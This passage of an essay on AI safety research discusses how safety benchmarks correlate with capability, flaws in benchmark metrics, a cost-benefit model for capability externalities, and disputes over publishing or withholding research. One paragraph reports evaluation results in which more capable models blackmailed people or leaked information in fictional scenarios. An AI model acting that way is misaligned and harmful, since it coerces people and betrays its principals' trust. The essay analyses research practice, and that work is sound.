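To judge what counted as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues correlated the capability tests with each other and found an average of 0.68. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The researchers treated anything below 0.40 as low.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
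|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; also used in research on supervision | 0.78 |
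| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two models' answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

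Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined correlated highly with capability, and that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which ones would. Among tests of robustness, for instance, scores on ANLI and other fixed sets of difficult examples rose with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not. Tests of moral knowledge also had high correlations and tests of behaviour did not, though Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

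These numbers come from models that companies have long since replaced. Among the models that Ren and colleagues list, Mixtral 8x22B has the highest capabilities score and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters has the lowest. A correlation over such a wide range may also be weak evidence about differences among the few best models.

The results for GPQA and QuALITY support a weaker conclusion than Ren and colleagues drew. They called both tests redundant measures of capability, which is true of a model's own score. But a supervision experiment can use GPQA to test whether a particular oversight method helps a weaker judge reach the right answer more often. The relevant result is then how much the judge improves, which they did not correlate with anything.

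### Two ways to measure calibration

Measuring the same property with a different formula is sometimes enough to separate safety from capability. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on the Brier score had a correlation with their rankings on accuracy of 0.96 for language models and 0.99 for image models. For root mean squared calibration error, a narrower measure, the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.15.

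The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. If a model gives every answer the same confidence c, and a fraction p of its answers are right, then in the simplest version of the score

Brier score = (p − c)² + p × (1 − p)

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second depends only on the model's accuracy and shrinks as accuracy rises above one half. Lower scores are better on both measures.

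| Model | Accuracy (p) | Confidence (c) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable but underconfident | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| Less knowledgeable, perfectly calibrated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |

An underconfident model can have a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one if it is more accurate. The Brier score can therefore mislead when used to compare the calibration of different models. It can work well for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy then stays much the same.

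### Should researchers leave alone what improves with scale?

Ren and colleagues ask safety researchers to give priority to metrics that are not highly correlated with scale. They start from the "bitter lesson", which holds that methods that exploit growing computing power usually win in the end. They conclude that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, the wider field will improve it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist or get worse. This extends Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to leave general capabilities to others, since safety researchers would also leave to others the parts of safety that improve with those capabilities.

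They do not claim that capable models are safe overall, and the results on weapons knowledge alone would count against that claim. They also suggest judging a new safety technique partly by whether developers' adoption of it makes a property improve with scale, because researchers could then move on to something else.

That suggestion complicates the main argument, because a high correlation may be a product of safety research. If companies give their most capable models the best safety training, safety scores will rise with capability only as long as somebody keeps improving the training. The base models, which had no chat training, provide a partial check. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among them, compared with 0.81 among the chat models, so most of that relationship probably didn't depend on safety training.

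A property can also improve with scale and still not improve enough. The clearest case is anomaly detection, from Hendrycks's own earlier work. Detection rose with accuracy, but the trend pointed to 88 per cent, and a hospital or power station might need far better than that. Under a simple reading of the 2024 rule, researchers would still have left the problem alone. Before leaving a problem to the wider field, researchers need to know what level the trend will reach and whether it will do so before the danger arrives.

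### A correlation between models and the effect of a method

The correlations in *Safetywashing* describe differences between models, but a researcher usually wants to know what her own method does. Suppose she trains model S from the example with a new method, and its truthfulness rises from 55 to 65 while its mathematics and reading scores stay the same. She has improved only safety, on a test with a correlation of 0.9. The correlation doesn't change, because S still ranks fourth. Another researcher might work on jailbreak resistance, a test with a correlation near zero, and create a capability externality because his method also raises mathematics scores.

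In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside had asked these questions separately for each research area: how much would progress in general capabilities help with the problem, and how much would progress on the problem help general capabilities? They expected better models to make better moral decisions, but they thought researchers could work on moral decisions without improving general capabilities. The 0.82 for ETHICS supports the first belief but is not evidence against the second.

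The direct way to test a single project is to apply its method to a model and compare that model with an otherwise identical one that did not receive it. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work, but they doubt that a rule requiring it would last. Early research on image corruption used metrics that adjusted for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to test for bias and includes questions whose answers are stated in the text as a comparison. Google DeepMind reported results on the comparison questions as a safety measure, even though those results had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

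Companies have a public-relations reason to report whichever test makes them look responsible, and academics have a similar reason when they apply for grants. Ren and colleagues therefore want tests designed to exclude capability, such as RMS calibration error, and want the makers of every new safety test to publish its correlation with capability. This is sensible protection against misleading announcements, but a researcher who wants to know the effect of her own work still needs the before-and-after comparison.

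### Do the results hold for newer models?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety tests and kept 48 tests for the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety concept. The capability tests ranked models in much the same order whether they were meant to measure knowledge or reasoning, which supports using a single capabilities component. The main patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

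Studies of how models behave when they could cause harm have found weaker relationships. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, and its safety scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with users' ratings of the same models.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correlations in tests for AI agents could change greatly as they added models. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the agent behaved unsafely. The correlation between the ability to recognise harmless records and general knowledge was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 among 20. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks, seemed to trade off among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of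 those 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

In the original sample of 21 models, more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40, a difference that could be due to chance.

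Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is larger than the smallest of these, but it includes several models from the same families, so it is less informative than 26 unrelated models would be. The very high correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate ones, such as −0.31 for jailbreaks, are less reliable.

Correlations also shift as models improve. ANLI was built from examples that fooled the best models of its time, so it probably measured something separate from general capabilities at first. Once models in general had improved, the examples became ordinary hard questions. A correlation found in 2024 is therefore not a permanent feature of a safety problem, and is worth measuring again.

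### Tests that miss the property they name

Even an up-to-date correlation can mislead if the test behind it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. BBQ, a bias test, includes questions such as which of two people, Maria or John, is strong, when the text says only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

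R-Judge has a different fault. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that calls every record unsafe scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69 without reading any of them. Wang and colleagues found that this program beat five of the 21 models they tested, even though all 21 could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tried to do it and failed, so an incompetent agent can look safe.

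Part of any correlation between tests may also come from how the answers are marked. Desai and colleagues found that tests in which a language model marks free-form answers resembled each other more than they resembled other tests of the same concept.

A low correlation with capability does not prove that a safety test is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero but measure nothing. And if a test meant to measure dishonesty actually measures accuracy, its high correlation with capability is a reason to build a better test rather than to leave work on dishonesty to the wider field.

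### The dispute over slope

Ren and colleagues describe a test as open to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation with capability and a high slope. The slope is the number of points by which the safety score rises, on a straight-line fit, for each extra point of capability. One reader objected that the methods section never defines the term and that the slope is not a separate piece of evidence. For a straight-line fit,

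slope = r × (s_safety / s_capability)

where r is the ordinary correlation and the two s values are the standard deviations of the scores. Every safety test in the study uses the same capabilities scores, so once r is known, the slope adds only how widely the models differ on the safety test.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the capabilities scores have a standard deviation of 2. The slope is 4 if the safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.4 if it is 1 point, and no company would bother to advertise so small a gain. The reader proposed reporting the spread of safety scores, or else the slope alone, since a test helps with safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with capability.

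This criticism doesn't change the correlations, but it affects how to interpret some of them. MACHIAVELLI had a low slope because scores on it barely differed between models. That could mean that the models behaved alike, or that the test was not sensitive enough to detect their differences.

### Classifying research by its approach

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that anyone can reliably sort research by its effects. His 2024 post *Defining alignment research* argues that important discoveries tend to be useful in many areas, often in ways nobody foresees. For example, techniques for supervising stronger models can catch misbehaviour but can also produce better training data. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how difficult alignment is. Ngo thinks most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work, since it improves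 performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to generalise far.

He proposes two other criteria. One is whether the research deals with a model's worst behaviour, which may be rare and hard to find, or with its average performance. The other is whether it tries to understand what happens inside the model or only to describe or change its behaviour. He borrows the terms "cognitivist" and "behaviourist" for these from the history of psychology. Together the criteria give a table, with his own examples:

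| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Research on optimisers | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scalable oversight means supervising models whose work people cannot fully check. AI control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right corner and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum between them.

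A researcher can apply this definition before she has any results, and in fields that lack well-established benchmarks, such as transparency and anomaly detection, which Ren and colleagues left out for that reason. The two approaches partly agree where they overlap. For example, Ngo places adversarial robustness in the worst-case column, and Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks had a low correlation with capability.

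Ngo concedes that the placement of each field is subjective. One reviewer of the post would replace "worst case" with robustness, meaning methods for situations where even one failure is unacceptable, and would also ask how precise the research is and whether it studies human preferences as well as the AI. Other readers preferred to classify work by its purpose. Oddly, designing a frontier model in order to study its safety would then count as alignment research, while studying neural networks out of curiosity would not.

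Ngo's definition also does not predict which safety research will advance capabilities. He puts mechanistic interpretability next to the alignment corner of his table, yet the work on induction heads gave designers of new language models a useful test. Ngo expects interpretability to help developers get more capable behaviour out of models, and notes that MIRI, a research institute that works on agent foundations, kept some of its work secret for fear of advancing capabilities. His table can help a researcher choose a project that the wider field is unlikely to do for her, but she still has to measure whether the finished method also makes models more capable.

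## When does caution about externalities cost more than it saves?

A safety researcher can avoid capability externalities by doing nothing, but then nobody gets the safety benefits of her work either. Caution is worthwhile only when it prevents more harm than it gives up in benefits. In the simplest version of this comparison, a project is worth doing if

R > d × c

Here R is how much the project lowers the probability of catastrophe, d is how many days sooner powerful AI arrives because of the project, and c is the risk that each lost day adds.

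Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether to publish a new method for detecting deception in language models. This example uses invented figures and expresses risks in percentage points.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the method removes (R) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Days by which it brings AI forward (d) | 2 | 3 |
| Risk that each lost day adds (c) | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Total risk added (d × c) | 0.004 | 0.06 |
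| Conclusion | Publish | Don't publish |

Ana is more optimistic than Ben on every line, but only their disagreement about c affects whether either would publish. If she accepts Ben's figure for R or for d, she still publishes. If she accepts his figure for c, the added risk rises to 0.04 and she doesn't. Ben changes his mind only if he accepts Ana's figure for c, which cuts his total to 0.006.

Their disagreement therefore has little to do with the method, and they could study it for months without resolving it. Ana's c implies that an extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, while Ben's implies about 7. They don't have to agree on an exact value. On Ana's other figures, the benefit and harm of publishing are equal when c is 0.02 / 2 = 0.01 points a day, or about 3.7 points a year, so she should publish unless she thinks an extra year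 would lower the risk by more than that.

Few people have estimated any of these quantities. One participant in a 2023 debate about publication guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 per cent, and the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. If powerful AI was ten years away, a 10 per cent change was about a year, which makes c between 0.0003 and 0.003 and supports Ana. If it was three years away, c was about three times as high. Christiano's guess that years of his own work brought AI forward by a few days suggests that two or three days is a high value of d for a single project.

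The value of a day can also change. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of Amodei's September 2026 essay by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives his two main reasons for slowing down now: AI systems that help build their successors are shortening the time between generations, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that the industry's safeguards were inadequate. Someone who accepts these reasons should use a higher c than in 2023, when much of the debate about excessive caution took place.

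### The charge of paralysis

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety researchers had become so afraid of speeding up AI that they were giving up useful work. It discusses "individual withdrawal", such as turning down a job at an AI company, avoiding a promising research topic or keeping a result private. Unlike a government ban, which would slow everyone, individual withdrawal slows only the people who already take the risk seriously.

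Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers worry about AI risk, and all of them leave. The company replaces 90 of them with people who don't worry. It has lost 1 per cent of its research staff, which might delay its work by three or four days a year, but the share of its researchers who worry has fallen from 10 per cent to zero. The numbers are invented, but the essay objects to this kind of trade-off.

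The essay predicts further losses. Companies that care about the risk fund much of the alignment research, so fewer such companies would mean fewer alignment jobs. Researchers outside the companies would have less computing power and weaker models, and the people building frontier systems would be less likely to read their work. Governments would also be less likely to act, because warnings carry more weight when leading AI researchers sign them.

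The only benefit the essay weighs against all this is some slowing of AI, since individuals who withdraw can't stop its development. The essay gives no figure for the delay and leaves readers to judge whether the delay is worth the downsides.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepted in a comment that most of these drawbacks were real, but wanted people to weigh each case separately. The essay's author replied that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes answered that timelines are part of the risk. He said some actions speed up AI very slightly and make it much safer, while others speed it up a lot for little safety benefit, and a person who decides in advance to ignore timelines can't tell them apart. Byrnes is right, because ignoring timelines means setting c to zero, which is a position on how much delay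 is worth, and the author claimed not to take one.

The author also suspected that fear makes people doubt uncertain benefits, such as the credibility that a worried AI researcher lends to warnings, but readily believe equally uncertain harms, such as a paper speeding up the field. That is a good reason to hold R and d to the same standard of evidence, but it doesn't justify leaving d out.

Byrnes thought the essay had overlooked a case in which silence is clearly better. Suppose a researcher has an idea that anyone building AGI will have to discover sooner or later. She can keep it to herself until somebody else publishes it, and then discuss the safety work that depends on it. This does little harm if the safety work can wait. If the work takes five years and the idea becomes public only two years before the danger arrives, she has saved some days but will finish the work too late, unless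 she can do most of it alone. Byrnes makes such decisions himself and finds them stressful, because he never learns whether he was right.

Other readers disputed the point about credibility. One argued that warnings are more convincing from people who don't work for AI companies, and named the professors Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The author replied that both had earned their standing by publishing AI research, and that withdrawal would discourage the next generation from doing the same. The reader thought that effect would take decades to matter much.

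Another commenter believed that the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need large models. If so, caution does little harm, because the research it slows is less valuable. If the commenter is wrong, caution slows useful experiments, though it may slow capabilities even more. The case for favoring theory is weaker in 2026 than in 2023, because agents running experiments on real models have made measurable progress on several alignment failures.

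The essay's best evidence comes from MIRI. In 2018 the institute decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. It feared that its way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. The essay quotes a later judgement, apparently from someone who had worked at MIRI, that the institute had too little evidence for this fear and "should have shared more". One reader added that MIRI no longer led the discussion of AI safety, partly because it had published so little. Another thought it reasonable for MIRI to have focused on doing research rather than explaining it while its ideas looked promising. Outsiders don't know what the institute withheld, so they can't tell what harm, if any, it prevented by not publishing.

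### Caution that defeats itself

Hendrycks and Woodside, who made low externalities a principle of their approach, also advised being "precautious but not self-defeating" in applying it. They granted that even a pure safety improvement could hasten dangerous AI a little, because companies are more likely to release a system that people consider safe. But they judged this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Someone who refused to accept even an effect that small would also have to stop discussing existential risk, since the discussion draws attention and investment to AI.

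The strictest standard would require alignment researchers to prove that their work had no capability externalities. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, thought they would never get anything done under this standard, and compared it to making renewable-energy researchers prove that their work emits no carbon.

#### Safety researchers as customers

Some people who worry about AI risk hesitate to pay for commercial models because the money helps companies build more powerful ones. Ngo called what safety researchers pay for ChatGPT negligible. He thought people who refused to pay were mostly concerned about the signal it sends, and he doubted that a community that avoided AI products would come to understand the technology well. One reader replied that it was reasonable not to fund a company that many people blamed for starting a race, and that climate activists who don't fly are harder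 for opponents to dismiss as hypocrites.

The financial effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose 2,000 safety researchers each pay $200 a month for a subscription from a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue. Together they would pay $4.8 million a year, or 0.024 per cent of its revenue. If the company's progress were proportional to its revenue, a year of these subscriptions would bring AI forward by about two hours, or just under four seconds per researcher.

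Research with agents costs much more. If all 2,000 researchers spent $3,000 every week, roughly the budget of one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents, that would come to $312 million a year, or about 1.6 per cent of the company's revenue. On the same assumption, it would bring AI forward by almost six days. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the money pays for the computing power the researchers use, and returns diminish. Even if it were right, the researchers' combined work for the year would only have to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points to make up for that on Ana's value for a day, or 0.11 on Ben's. A single subscriber has no reason to worry, but a large programme of automated research could reasonably take into account how much its spending speeds up AI.

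### What to publish

Publishing needs more care than paying for a subscription, because one finding can affect the whole field and nobody can take it back. The safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this risk in interpretability research in April 2023, partly in response to H3. They concluded that no single rule fits every finding and that researchers should weigh how much a result helps alignment against how much it could help capabilities.

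Their criteria depend largely on the type of result:

- A basic insight into how networks work carries the most risk, because it can lead to new designs or training methods.
- A technique for detecting something inside a model, such as a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), carries less.
- Further evidence for a known finding, such as one more example of a mechanism that others have described, carries very little.

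They advised researchers to be cautious by default, to ask someone more experienced when in doubt, and to consider which readers they need to reach. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group working on similar problems, so researchers can share harmless results with everyone but show risky ones to a few trusted people first.

They also warned against taking comfort from a good record, because a few findings account for most of the impact. Suppose one finding in 50 brings AI forward by 50 days and the others have no effect. Each finding then brings AI forward by one day on average, but a researcher who publishes five of them has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no harm.

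Some findings are better kept private even if publishing them wouldn't advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested holding some tests for deception in reserve, so that companies can't train their models to pass all of them.

Asked for his view, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda was much less worried. He thought interpretability was important for alignment but still at an early stage, and needed many more people, including academics who are excited about capabilities. He thought barriers to publishing would drive such people away. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard and thought the indirect effects of research were too hard to trace. He would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He also thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish, since most work that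 is too harmful to publish is probably not worth doing.

Nanda was especially concerned about newcomers, many of whom he found very stressed about causing harm. A first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a real advance in capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan gave beginners similar advice. In the comparison, a beginner's d is almost zero, while frightening her off may mean losing a whole career of safety research.

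A critic in the same discussion thought researchers overestimate the benefits of publishing. Exciting papers attract people who want to build better models as well as people who want to understand them, so the critic preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops. That would avoid some leakage, but organisers would have to recognise promising people in advance, and an unknown student would probably not get an invitation.

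### Sharing within a trusted group

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023), Nate Soares of MIRI accepts much of the case for openness but expects it to stop holding as the field advances. He guesses that interpretability research is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But if researchers ever learn enough to make a real difference to safety, he expects them to find serious capability improvements first, and thinks they will need to start working in private before then. He would like a network of people from different organisations who share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He admits that limiting the spread of ideas slows research, and thinks that people who want more secrecy should seek it first for capabilities research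 that is now done openly.

Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability tools help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they help alignment. If so, success is not by itself a reason to stop publishing, because R and d grow together and the result of comparing them stays the same. Soares's conclusion needs a further premise, such as his expectation that the capability gains will come first. It would also follow if success comes late, when each day is worth more.

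One reader objected that Soares treats interpretability as a search for insights, when much of its value may lie in tools. Tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults, which a closed group can't reproduce. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models five years later. To make up for those six months, the tools would need to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points using Ana's value for a day, or about 3.7 using Ben's.

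A closed network is also hard to keep closed. If each of 100 members has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent. A network of 20 has an 18 per cent chance, but it also has fewer people to find its mistakes.

A company can choose options between secrecy and full release. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing findings, methods and models, so a company can release one and keep the others private. The table compares the main options.

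| Option | Who can check the result | Who can build on it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything, including code | Anyone | Anyone, including capabilities researchers |
| Publish the finding but not the method | Readers can assess the reasoning but can't repeat the work | Anyone who can work out the method |
| Publish after a delay | Anyone, but months late | Anyone, but months late |
| Share within a trusted network | Members | Members |
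| Let outside inspectors in | The inspectors, as far as their access allows | Readers of any report they publish |
| Keep it internal | Colleagues | Colleagues |

Delaying publication slows capabilities only until somebody else makes the same discovery. If a rival would find a result in two months, a six-month embargo slows capabilities by two months at most, but safety researchers elsewhere may lose those two months as well.

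### What companies do now

The best-documented recent policy restricting AI publication concerns commercial advantage more than safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI, and says researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

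An embargo like this may slow the spread of new capabilities, whatever its motive, but a company protecting its market position will also withhold results that carry little capability risk. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had withheld work showing that its own models performed worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Customers and safety researchers could have used both. Similarly, Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* cites a Wired report that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, and that at least two employees had left partly for this reason. Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria would not justify withholding such work.

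Companies also delay releasing models, which has downsides for safety research. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between a company's internal and public models leaves society less able to understand and react to AI, and deprives outside safety researchers of useful tools.

Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access to investigate, and METR then published a report. The public learned far more from this outside inspection than it would have from an internal inquiry, and OpenAI didn't have to release the model. However, OpenAI decided who got access and for how long.

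Sharing by individual employees has gone less well. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to the researchers' letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders don't know what information was involved, so they can't judge who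 is right. Either way, an employee who wants to share safety findings with another organisation now has good reason to get written permission first.

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. American competition law seems to allow companies to exchange technical findings. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about computer attacks and defences, as long as they don't share prices, output or strategic plans. Current and former officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption to share safety information in the same way.

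Soares's network would be harder to fit under that policy, because its members also promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. If competing companies made this promise, a court might see it as an agreement to slow innovation, the problem Holland & Knight identify in pacing agreements. A network of individual academics would probably attract less attention, but it would have less access to frontier models.

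### Has anyone tested these policies?

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of any of these policies. The evidence from MIRI is one insider's judgement of one organisation. The reports about DeepMind describe its rules and some researchers' frustration with them, but don't show whether the embargo delayed anyone else's progress. Nor does anyone seem to have compared a group that followed Hobbhahn and Chan's advice with one that published freely.

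A company could collect some of the evidence with little effort by keeping a dated list of the findings it withholds and recording when someone outside publishes each one. If most of them appear within a few weeks, secrecy is gaining very little time. If they take years, secrecy may be delaying capabilities considerably, and the company should then ask safety researchers what they could have done with the findings in the meantime. DeepMind's embargo would suit this test well, since each paper has a completion date and a release date.
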